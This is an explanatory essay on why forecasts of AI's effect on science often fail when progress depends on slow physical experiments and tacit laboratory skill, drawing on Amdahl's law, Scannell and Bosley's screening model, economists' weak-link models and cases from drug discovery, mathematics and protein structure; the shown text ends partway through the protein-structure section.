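# Why AI capability forecasts often fail on questions that depend on physical experiments and tacit laboratory skill

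## What is being forecast, and what laboratory skill is

Governments, drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all plan around forecasts of what AI will do for science. These forecasts are of two kinds. A capability forecast is about what an AI system will be able to do, for example that some model will answer 90% of the questions on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) by the end of 2027. An outcome forecast is about what will happen in the world as a result, for example that a drug with an AI-designed molecule will enter human trials by 2028, or that vaccine development will take half as long as it does now. Anyone with access to the model can settle the capability forecast in an afternoon by running the benchmark. Outcomes also depend on chemicals, animals, patients, regulators and people with manual skill.

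Critics often complain that forecasters see AI test scores rise and expect cures to arrive at the same pace. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how past forecasts turned out, and some forecasters greatly underestimated what machines would do.

### From a molecule to a patient

Suppose an AI system proposes a promising molecule this afternoon, and we want to forecast when a patient will receive it. So far all the work has been in silico, meaning on a computer, with no physical experiment. Next, somebody has to make the molecule in a wet lab, a laboratory where people or machines handle cells, chemicals and other physical material. This can be quick. *onepot CORE* (2026), a paper from a company that offers automated synthesis, reports that the chemistry for its first order of 50 compounds took one to two days. The whole order took about twelve days because the company had to wait for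 suppliers to ship the ingredients.

Researchers next test the candidate drug on the target protein, on cells and in animals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Step 2* that they must check for toxicity, the potential to cause serious harm, before trying a drug in people. The FDA's *Step 3* describes the stages that follow. The developer submits animal data, manufacturing information and a trial plan, and a review team has 30 days to respond. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months, and about 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years, and about a third of drugs move on to Phase 3. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years, and 25–30% of drugs get through it. Together, these rates imply that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 complete Phase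 3 successfully. *Query Matters* (Williams, Pickett and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole process at 10 to 15 years, including around four years before human trials.

A forecaster who knows that a model designs good molecules knows only about the first step of drug development. Better molecules might well pass more trials, which would matter a great deal, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for a year.

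### One round of an experiment

Much of the physical work before the trials is done in repeated experimental cycles. A cycle is one round of designing an experiment, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next; drug chemists call theirs the design–make–test–analyse cycle. A Google project clearly shows where the computer work ends and the lab work begins. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had AI agents (programs that plan and carry out many steps with software tools) design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a chosen protein. The targets were thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme for which chemists already know good aptamers, and myoglobin, a muscle protein with no natural groove for DNA.

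In each round, the agents wrote roughly 1,000 DNA sequences on a computer, and a supplier synthesised the strands. People at the bench mixed the strands with magnetic beads that carried the protein, washed away any that had not stuck, copied the remaining DNA and ran it through a sequencing machine. Back on the computer, the researchers matched the readings to the designs, and the agents analysed the counts and designed the next batch. A round took about ten days, including synthesis and delivery. For a designed protein, the same loop takes three to six weeks, because somebody has to build the gene, put it into cells, grow the cells and purify the protein they make.

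Only laboratory testing exposed the faults in the first designs. None of the 167 new thrombin designs in round one bound, because the fixed end pieces that every strand carries for copying had paired up with the part meant to bind. On myoglobin, the share of designs that bound fell from 10.2% to 3.7% in round two, because the agents had relied on the G-quadruplex, a compact fold that sticks to almost anything. The agents found the pattern in the sequencing counts and switched to other shapes. In round three, 33.5% of the new myoglobin designs and 42.1% of the thrombin designs bound their target. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the agents' reasoning, since Cutts and colleagues moved to a more specialised agent system after round one and ran no comparison group without feedback.

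The same team tested whether software could have replaced the beads by checking whether any of twelve computed scores could pick out the binders in the third-round myoglobin library. Ten did about as well as chance, or worse. The two that did better measure only how stably and cleanly a strand folds, and use no information about the protein. The comparison covered only tools with open licences, so a commercial one may do better.

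Research can go much faster when a computed score replaces a laboratory test. Williams and colleagues simulated a drug chemistry cycle that replaced the test with a docking score, a computed estimate of how well a molecule fits a protein. A round of ten molecules took 37.5 minutes. They estimate that a real round would take at least 13 days, six for synthesis and seven for testing, which makes the simulation about 500 times faster. Over 150 consecutive rounds, the difference is four days versus more than five years. But they acknowledge that docking scores often fail to track measured binding closely, and the usefulness of the speed depends on the score's predictive validity, which is how well a substitute test predicts the result that matters.

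### Tacit knowledge

A protocol, the written recipe for an experiment, rarely contains everything a person needs to carry it out. Even the aptamer project had small signs of this. All four published thrombin aptamers worked in Google's set-up, but none of four published myoglobin aptamers did, perhaps because the salts differed or the protein sat differently on the beads. When two operators screened the third-round pool separately, their yes-or-no calls for thrombin agreed on 85% of the strands after correction for background. Sequencing noise could explain part of the disagreement, and differences in the operators' technique could explain another part.

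The know-how that the protocol leaves out is usually called tacit knowledge. People have it but have not put it into written instructions, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a mistaken theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole act and relies on the small movements that make it up without focusing on them. Focusing on the movements disrupts the act, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Motion studies can identify some of the movements, but a learner who has drilled each one must still learn to combine them. Polanyi thought the same was true of recognition. A medical student can learn the symptoms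 of a disease from a textbook but be unable to use that knowledge without practice at the bedside.

This account combines kinds of knowledge that are tacit for different reasons, and those reasons matter to a forecaster. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge, he writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the newcomer needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge lives in the body. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working among its members. Monoskop's *Harry Collins*, a summary of his 2010 book, uses the bicycle example again: balance is somatic, but riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge. In a laboratory, relational knowledge might be that everyone keeps a certain tube on ice, which nobody has thought to write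 down. Somatic knowledge might be a steady hand, and collective knowledge might be a sense of how messy a result can be before colleagues stop believing it.

Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit, but not collective tacit knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". All three kinds usually occur together in one task and feel alike to the person learning it, so a laboratory that fails to repeat another's experiment cannot easily tell which kind it lacks.

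### What a machine could acquire

A model that learns from text can pick up relational tacit knowledge once somebody has written it down, for example in a laboratory notebook. *Notes2Skills* (2026) describes a way to turn these notebooks into instructions for AI agents while keeping the scientist's own doubts, such as a remark that part of a measurement looks unreliable. It does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never recorded.

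A camera records the order and timing of movements, including habits the scientist would never think to mention, but it misses touch. For *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists about their hands-on work, including staff at a nuclear fusion company. They point out that video cannot capture how a fuel capsule feels right or wrong under a precision tool. A robot with force sensors might capture it. If Collins is right about somatic knowledge, nothing in principle prevents this, and the robot need not copy the human method. It can hold a pipette in a clamp and weigh the drop. In practice, robot arms for pipetting are still expensive and inflexible, according to Hou and colleagues, and most academic laboratories do without them.

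Researchers disagree about whether language models can acquire the collective kind. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that models learn from writing, whereas scientists at a research frontier decide what to trust largely by talking within small, closed groups. It cites a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. The paper looked professional, but specialists ignored it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and partly because of tacit judgements about its style. Still, *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) allows that models might one day follow speech and recognise objects well enough to get the equivalent of a child's first socialisation. At least some of the barrier is therefore a lack of access, which a laboratory could reduce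 by recording its meetings. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) also reports a 2025 argument by Budding that language models can acquire tacit knowledge. But Budding defines tacit knowledge by the internal structure of the system, so a model could meet the definition and still be useless for handling a vial of cells.

Collins and Thorne think the barrier is higher in some fields than in others. They write that molecular biologists disagree so little about procedure that their science advances by solving large numbers of set puzzles, limited only by time and resources. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not contribute to this work. Their example makes it harder to blame failed forecasts on tacit knowledge in general, because molecular biology is a wet-lab science. If forecasts fail there, slow experiments, cost or manual skill would seem more likely causes than the unwritten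 judgement of a closed group.

### How to judge a forecast

A forecast needs a date and a question clear enough that two people who disagree about the forecast would later agree on whether it came true. "AI will transform drug discovery" has neither. "By 31 December 2030 the FDA will have approved a drug whose molecule an AI system proposed" is much better, although somebody must decide beforehand what counts as proposing. A forecast also needs a probability or a range to show how sure the forecaster was.

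A forecast can then be wrong about level, timing or the size of an effect. Someone who expected a tenth of the third-round thrombin designs to bind would have been wrong about the level, since 42% did. Someone who expects a drug in trials by 2028 and sees it there in 2030 is wrong about timing. Effects are harder to check. To say that AI halved the time to a trial, one has to know how long the work would have taken without AI. Uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, requires the same kind of comparison. Errors in level and timing are also linked. If a quantity doubles every four months, a forecast with the right curve placed six months late will be off by nearly a factor of three on any given day. If the quantity barely changes from year to year, a small error in level can mean a decade's error in timing.

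The Brier score is a common measure for yes-or-no questions. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and confident misses raise the score sharply. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that did not happen scores 0.81 on that question, while one who gave 60% scores 0.36. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

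Overconfidence and bias are separate faults. Suppose a forecaster gives date ranges for ten events, each meant to contain the true date nine times in ten. If two events come before their ranges and two after, the ranges were too narrow and should be wider. If all four misses come after their ranges, the forecaster is probably also too optimistic and should shift the ranges later. Averaging the errors would hide the overconfidence in the first case, because the early and late misses would cancel out.

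A single missed forecast is weak evidence of poor forecasting. One in five of the things a good forecaster calls 80% likely should fail to happen, and in a set of ten independent forecasts at 80%, four or more will miss about one time in eight by luck alone. Forecasts about AI in the laboratory are also seldom independent, because a single surprise, such as a sudden advance in models or a shortage of some reagent, can make a dozen of them wrong at once. A miss at 99%, however, should worry the forecaster.

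AI forecasts have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. Collins and Thorne apply "von Neumann's Constant" to human-like AI: the rule that a major breakthrough is always some number of years away, no matter when the prediction is made. They also grant that AI keeps producing startling advances, most of which critics had declared impossible. One critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. According to Collins, Dreyfus reasoned that grandmasters see the board as a whole in a way nobody can fully explain, while a computer can only search through moves, which multiply too fast to follow. The computer won without the grandmaster's tacit skill, by searching only a little further than people expected and roughly estimating which side stood better. A machine might similarly do laboratory work without human bench skill. But later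 chess programs could also learn by playing millions of games against themselves in a day or two, whereas each round with Google's DNA strands took ten days.

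## Theory: how slow experiments limit the gain from faster thinking

If the AI agents in Google's aptamer project had designed each batch of DNA instantly, the synthesis, delivery and bench work would still have taken just as long. The project would have saved only the part of each ten-day round spent on design. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate this kind of limit, and people who doubt that AI will soon transform laboratory science often rely on it.

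### Amdahl's law

Let a project take a total time *T*, and let a new tool speed up a share *p* of that time by a factor *s*. The rest of the work takes (1 − *p*)*T*, as before. The work that the tool helps with used to take *pT* and now takes *pT*/*s*. Dividing the old total by the new one cancels *T* and gives the overall speed-up:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* (Blekhman, 2026) describes a hypothetical research project that spends 5% of its time on reading the literature and forming hypotheses. If AI makes that part 100 times faster, *S* is 1/(0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.05, and a two-year project finishes about five weeks early. If thinking takes half the time and AI makes it only ten times faster, *S* is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even infinitely fast thinking would not shorten the other half of the project, so the ceiling is 2. In general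 the ceiling is 1/(1 − *p*), and a project cannot go ten times faster unless the tool speeds up at least 90% of it. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the law to aviation, where airlines would have to retrain pilots and replace expensive fleets. If AI can address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck, perfect AI gives a speed-up of about 1.4.

The arithmetic is not in dispute, but *p* is a guess in both essays, and the answer depends far more on *p* than on *s*. The value of *p* also depends on which stages of research are counted. Blekhman's list of bottlenecks includes the 12 to 18 months it takes to get a grant, months of ethics approvals, and peer review that can take years. Someone estimating only how long a chemistry team needs to improve a molecule would leave all of these out and get a larger *p* for the same AI system.

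### Fewer, faster and parallel experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. In research it may not, because somebody who thinks better may need fewer experiments. A slightly fuller model counts the experimental cycles. If a project needs *n* cycles, one after another, and each takes *d* weeks of thinking and *e* weeks of experiment, then

*T* = *n*(*d* + *e*)

The table starts from an invented but ordinary-looking project of ten cycles and changes one thing at a time.

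| Change | *n* | *d* (weeks) | *e* (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 6 | 80 | 1 |
| Faster thinking | 10 | 0.1 | 6 | 61 | 1.3 |
| Fewer cycles | 4 | 2 | 6 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Faster thinking, fewer cycles | 4 | 0.1 | 6 | about 24 | 3.3 |
| The same, with faster experiments | 4 | 0.1 | 2 | about 8 | 9.5 |

The second row follows from Amdahl's law with *p* = 0.25 and *s* = 20. Thinking now takes only 0.1 weeks per cycle, so another tenfold cut in thinking time would save less than a week out of 61, whereas avoiding a single cycle would save six.

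The main reply to bottleneck arguments is that AI could reduce the number of experimental cycles needed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could choose better experiments and learn more from the first round, so that the second goes straight to the key questions. Faster thinking can help with this. If an hour's worth of expert thought takes almost no time or money, a team can do a thousand hours' worth before each experiment.

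How far *n* can fall depends on how much people already know. Suppose that 1,000 explanations of a result are equally likely, and that each experiment gives a yes or a no. At best, each experiment halves the list, so finding the right explanation takes about ten experiments. A scientist who could use the existing literature to rule out all but 16 would need only four. More intelligence can shorten the list, but at some point the only way to learn which explanation is true is to run an experiment. In Google's aptamer work, a more careful designer might have avoided the faulty pairing that spoiled the first thrombin round, because DNA pairs by well-known rules. It is much less clear that anyone could have foreseen that the published myoglobin aptamers would fail.

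Teams can also run experiments side by side. A laboratory that could test all 1,000 explanations at once would need only one round, and Google's large batches of strands used the same principle. Running experiments side by side doesn't help when the second depends on the result of the first. If ten teams each take on a different 61-week project, ten projects finish instead of one, but none finishes before week 61. So extra teams should raise a forecast of how many drugs will enter trials in 2030 but hardly change a forecast of when one particular drug will.

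The remaining option is to shorten the experiment itself, as Google did by working with DNA strands rather than proteins. Replacing the experiment with a calculation, as Williams and colleagues did with a docking simulation, is faster still. But if the score is misleading, the team can go through extra cycles or end up with the wrong molecule.

### When every step has to work

In the model above, every experiment works. In practice, many protocols have several steps, and one bad step ruins the result. If there are eight steps, each works 90% of the time, and they fail independently, all eight work with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Perfecting one step raises this only to 48%. For the whole protocol to work 90% of the time, each step would have to work almost 99% of the time. It is therefore risky to infer that an AI system can complete a project because it does well on each part.

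But the 43% assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. When they don't, the chance of completing the protocol is the chance that the first step works, multiplied by the chance that the second works *given that the first did*, and so on. Those later chances are often higher than the steps' average success rates, because a skilled technician or a clean room can improve every step. For example, if four laboratories in five have the skill a protocol requires and get each step right 99% of the time, while the fifth lacks it and manages 54%, each step still works 90% of the time on average. Yet the full protocol works in 74% of attempts, and nearly all the successes come from the skilled laboratories. If a single common cause decided whether all the steps worked, the full protocol would succeed 90% of the time. A forecaster who multiplies average success rates can therefore greatly underestimate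 a good laboratory's chance of success and overestimate a poor one's. The FDA's figures for drug trials avoid this problem, since each gives the share of drugs moving on among those that reached that phase.

The delay from a failed step also depends on how much work the team has to repeat. If the team notices the failure at once and can repeat the step, eight steps take about nine attempts on average. If the fault shows up only at the end and the team has to start again, it will need 2.3 full runs on average. In the model of cycles, the first case makes *e* slightly longer, while the second more than doubles *n*.

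### Better tests against more candidates

In drug discovery, researchers test many candidates at each stage and pass the few that score best on to a more expensive test. AI can greatly increase the number of candidates, and the question is how much this helps.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a model to explain why drug research had become so much more expensive while its tools improved. In the model, every candidate has one score for its result on a cheap test, such as binding to a protein in a dish, and another for how well it would really do, for example in patients. Both scores follow bell curves, and the correlation between them, ρ, is the test's predictive validity. At ρ = 1 the test ranks the candidates perfectly, and at ρ = 0 it ranks them no better than chance. Researchers keep every candidate whose test result is above a cut-off. Testing more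 candidates lets them raise that cut-off, so they can keep the best one in 100 if they test 100 candidates and the best one in 1,000 if they test 1,000.

Suppose that one candidate in 100 is good enough to succeed and that ρ is 0.4. A candidate that scores just inside the top 1 in 10,000 then has about an 18% chance of being good enough. If the laboratory tests ten times as many candidates and raises the cutoff to the top 1 in 100,000, a candidate at the cutoff has a 25% chance. If it instead keeps the original number and uses a test with ρ = 0.5, the chance is 29%, so the small improvement in the test helps more than testing ten times as many candidates.

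Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern over much of the range they examined, and in part of that range a gain of 0.1 in ρ could offset even a hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. Testing several orders of magnitude more candidates hardly helped when ρ was very low, but testing more helped a lot when ρ was high and good candidates were very rare. The result is therefore a case against large searches that use a poor test, such as most of the computed scores that Cutts and colleagues tried on myoglobin, and not against large searches in general.

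Adding more tests can make up for poor ones, but the process then loses more good candidates and has to screen more to find each one. Scannell and Bosley simulated four tests in a row, each passing the top tenth of all candidates, with every test equally correlated with the others and with the final outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the process screened 22 candidates for each good one it found, and 9% of those it approved were duds. At 0.3, it screened about 739, and 52% were duds. The process loses far fewer good candidates when its tests agree, because a candidate that passes one will probably pass the next. But a second test that closely tracks the first and only weakly tracks the outcome can make the final choices worse, which is a reason for caution when two programs trained on similar data select the same molecule.

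The model is a simplification, though other probability distributions often gave similar results. It shows how sensitive research is to predictive validity, but does not establish what happened in the drug industry. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that costs rose because good tests led to good treatments, and researchers then moved on to diseases for which they had only worse tests.

Forecasting is harder because ρ is difficult to observe. Anyone can count the molecules a system proposes, and companies readily announce the number, but Scannell and Bosley think most people in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 in ρ as small or unknowable. AI could well raise ρ, and Amodei hopes it will, through cell and animal models that better predict what happens in people. That would be more useful than a longer list of candidates, but the gain would be hard to detect until the clinical results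 came in.

### Weak links in the economy

Some economists have made the bottleneck argument for whole economies. They often begin with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal, the O-ring, failed. Making everything else about the shuttle twice as good would not have saved it. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes how the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this to computing. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

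The key quantity in these models is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Tea from one supplier replaces tea from another almost perfectly, so the elasticity between them is very high. Tea doesn't replace cups, so the elasticity between those is close to zero. The dividing line is σ = 1. Below it, when something gets cheaper, people use more of it but spend a smaller share of their budget on it, and a larger share goes to the things that stay expensive.

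Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write total output *Y* in terms of the output *Y*ᵢ of each task:

*Y* = (Σ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

With two tasks and σ = ½, this becomes 1/(1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂). If both tasks produce 1 unit, total output is ½. If the first task's output then grows without limit, total output approaches 1, which is double the starting value. Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling of 2 when *p* = 0.5, because the two formulas are the same when σ is ½.

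*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) connects automation with Baumol's cost disease, the observation that fast-improving sectors such as farming tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slow-improving ones grow. Economic growth then depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, which in a laboratory might be experiments on mice.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the effect in American data. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from better machines, so most of the growth came from automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks firms had automated in which year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a shaky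 step that they call "heroic".

Their simulations of future growth vary widely. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of these simulations, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two groups disagree so much largely because economists take weak links so seriously.

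Benjamin Jones, a Northwestern University economist who had written with Aghion, applied the argument to research again. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) divides research into tasks and calculates how much faster a fixed budget would produce results if AI improved. The speedup depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the main examples, σ is ½ and a third of the budget goes on equipment and other things besides researchers' pay. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law alone gives 1.5. The rest comes from moving the money saved to the remaining tasks, which makes those 1.5 times faster as well. If AI can do only half of the non-labour tasks, the gain shrinks from 2.25 to 1.44, because better AI doesn't speed up the other half, such as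 running a centrifuge.

The gain is far larger when AI takes over the researchers' own tasks. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of these tasks makes research four times faster, and automating 90% makes it 225 times faster. A tenfold acceleration requires automating about half. Benjamin Jones therefore expects the effect to vary greatly between fields. In pure mathematics and software, nearly every task consists of thinking. Experiments make up a large share of the work in drug development and particle physics, so even superintelligence might accelerate those fields only modestly.

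The value of ½ is roughly the median found in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study looked at how the output of teams depends on the people in them, so applying the value to machines is a big extrapolation. Jones supports it by noting that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

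The same reasoning explains why a good benchmark score can mislead. A typical mathematics benchmark gives every answer equal weight, so ten easy successes can make up for one failure, which they can't do in a project with strong bottlenecks. Jones proposes that test designers start from a research outcome, list the tasks that lead to it, and combine the scores in a way that reflects how much failing one task limits the outcome.

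### The argument over biology

The phrase "marginal returns to intelligence", which Benjamin Jones set out to quantify, comes from Amodei. Amodei asks when more intelligence stops helping with a task, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. His essay lists possible limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and physics.

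Amodei makes two forecasts. The first, about capability, is that "powerful AI" might arrive as early as 2026. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can run as millions of copies, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can direct experiments through people or robots. The second, about outcomes, is that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine will make the progress that human scientists would have made in 50 to 100 years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise argues that AI able to replace human researchers would bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

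Amodei bases his case for such a large gain on the history of biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that AI systems could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

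This is suggestive, but it looks stronger in hindsight. Someone reviewing the oddities of bacterial genetics in 1990 would have found many that might be useful, and would have had to test them to learn which one was. Repeated success may also reflect a well-equipped laboratory and the best students as much as a better mind. How much AI would gain here depends on how well it can pick the one promising oddity before anyone tests it, which is Scannell and Bosley's ρ applied to scientific judgement.

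Amodei accepts much of the bottleneck argument. Both *n* and *e* have minimum values, because each experiment takes a certain time and researchers must run some number of rounds to learn what nobody can deduce. Four rounds of a six-month animal study take two years however good the thinking is. As Amodei says, that rules out a century of progress in a single year, but it leaves room for a good deal of progress within ten. Amodei argues that clinical trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, and regulators cleared the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months. Even a large effect on ageing, though, would take decades to show unless researchers found a reliable early sign of it.

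Amodei and the economists disagree less than it first appears. Amodei expects better thinking to replace many experiments, which lowers *n*, or in the economists' terms raises the elasticity of substitution, σ. Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people must still decide which hypothesis to test, whereas Amodei expects AI to do this. Benjamin Jones's condition is harder to satisfy. If σ is ½ and more than half of researchers' tasks need something beyond a computer, millions of artificial geniuses would not speed research up tenfold. An AI system that tells a graduate student what to pipette takes over the planning, but the student still has to do the pipetting. Robots could change that, and Amodei includes them in his argument.

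Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply from within biology, argues that compressing a century of biological progress into a decade would require much faster experiments and better datasets. It looks for ways to get both for work on cells. This is closer to a list of conditions for Amodei's forecast than a rejection of it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton look mostly at a delay that *n*(*d* + *e*) leaves out, the time between an invention and its adoption. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, their essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention, turning an invention into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it. They regard most advances in generative AI so far as inventions. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products and warns that testing a model does not establish whether a product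 is useful. Amodei anticipates part of this objection and answers that medicine is unusual because doctors and patients generally take up a drug once it exists.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge the common view that science must speed up once researchers use AI at every stage. Blekhman gives one reason to doubt that view: AI makes it easier to produce papers but not knowledge. If so, a forecaster who measures progress by publications will mistake the extra papers for faster progress.

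Blekhman disagrees with Amodei mainly about *p*. Blekhman means the AI tools that researchers use now, which search the literature, propose hypotheses and analyse data, whereas Amodei means a "virtual biologist" that also designs and directs the experiments, so both could be right about the AI they describe. Blekhman expects large gains eventually, once institutions fix the slow parts, citing Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby, and Blekhman concludes that the speed-up did not come from the AI.

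That is a fair account of where the time went, but shortening the experiments also increases the gain from faster thinking. In the ten-cycle project with six-week experiments, cutting thinking time from two weeks to 0.1 weeks per cycle made the whole project 1.3 times faster. If each experiment took one day, the same cut would shorten the project from about 21 weeks to two and a half, making it nearly nine times faster. A laboratory that has removed its other delays would therefore gain much more from a faster designer than the ordinary laboratory in Blekhman's example.

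## Comparisons between fields: where computation replaced experiments and where it did not

Fields differ greatly in how many experiments they need and how long each one takes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Many problems lie between these extremes. Hurricanes, for example, are physical events that nobody can speed up, but an AI model now predicts their paths better than the official forecasters do.

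The theory of bottlenecks suggests five properties that might separate the fields. The first is the cost and speed of checking an answer, which sets *e*, the length of each experiment in *n*(*d* + *e*). The second is an existing store of good data, which can reduce *n*, the number of new experiments. The third is a faithful simulator, a program whose output closely tracks the real outcome, which can replace some experiments altogether. The fourth is noise, because a team has to repeat an experiment whose result varies by chance, and doubling the noise means about four times as many repeats. The fifth is whether a team can run many trials in parallel or has to finish each one before starting the next.

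These properties overlap, because an archive and a simulator both let a team check an answer without a new experiment. Checking can therefore be quick even in a field where laboratory work is slow.

### Mathematics: nothing to wait for

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a proof that it can. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. It uses a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which one of the official versions of the problem allows.

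OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which each carry a $1 million prize. For the Navier-Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours settling a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had run the whole time, a single agent would need about a century to do the same amount of work.

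Another OpenAI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. That check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine. But it came after the search, so it cannot explain how the agents told good ideas from bad ones during the search. They could reason about each other's work and run code without having to wait for a delivery or a cell culture. Useful checking can also be done in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system that pairs a proof writer with a checker that reads the proof and sends back its flaws. In February 2026, Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems within a week.

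The 88 hours exclude a lot of earlier work. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which gave them much of the mathematical literature. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year working with language models on an approach by two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge used it to prove breakdown for the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about this work. It acknowledges that they proved that result first and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released.

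Mathematics has all five properties, if we accept that it needs no simulator because a computer can work on mathematical objects directly. But it already had most of them in 1990, and the problem stayed open. Because results were easy to check, computing power could replace human effort once the models were good enough, but nobody could predict from this when they would be.

### Protein structure: half a century of experiments in an archive

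A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can find this shape by crystallizing the protein and firing X-rays at the crystals, or by freezing the protein and imaging it with an electron microscope. Either method can take months or years. From the 1970s on, researchers hoped to compute the shape from the sequence of amino acids instead.

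Protein structure prediction had an unusually good way to measure its progress. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have predicted the structures of proteins from their sequences before the experimental answers are public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with those answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the chain lies in the right place. A score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. On the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to use as a template, the best team's median score in 2016 was about 40. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, scored just under 60 on this group in 2018. Its redesigned successor scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020 and 92 across all proteins. Venki Ramakrishnan, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome,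 said this had happened decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

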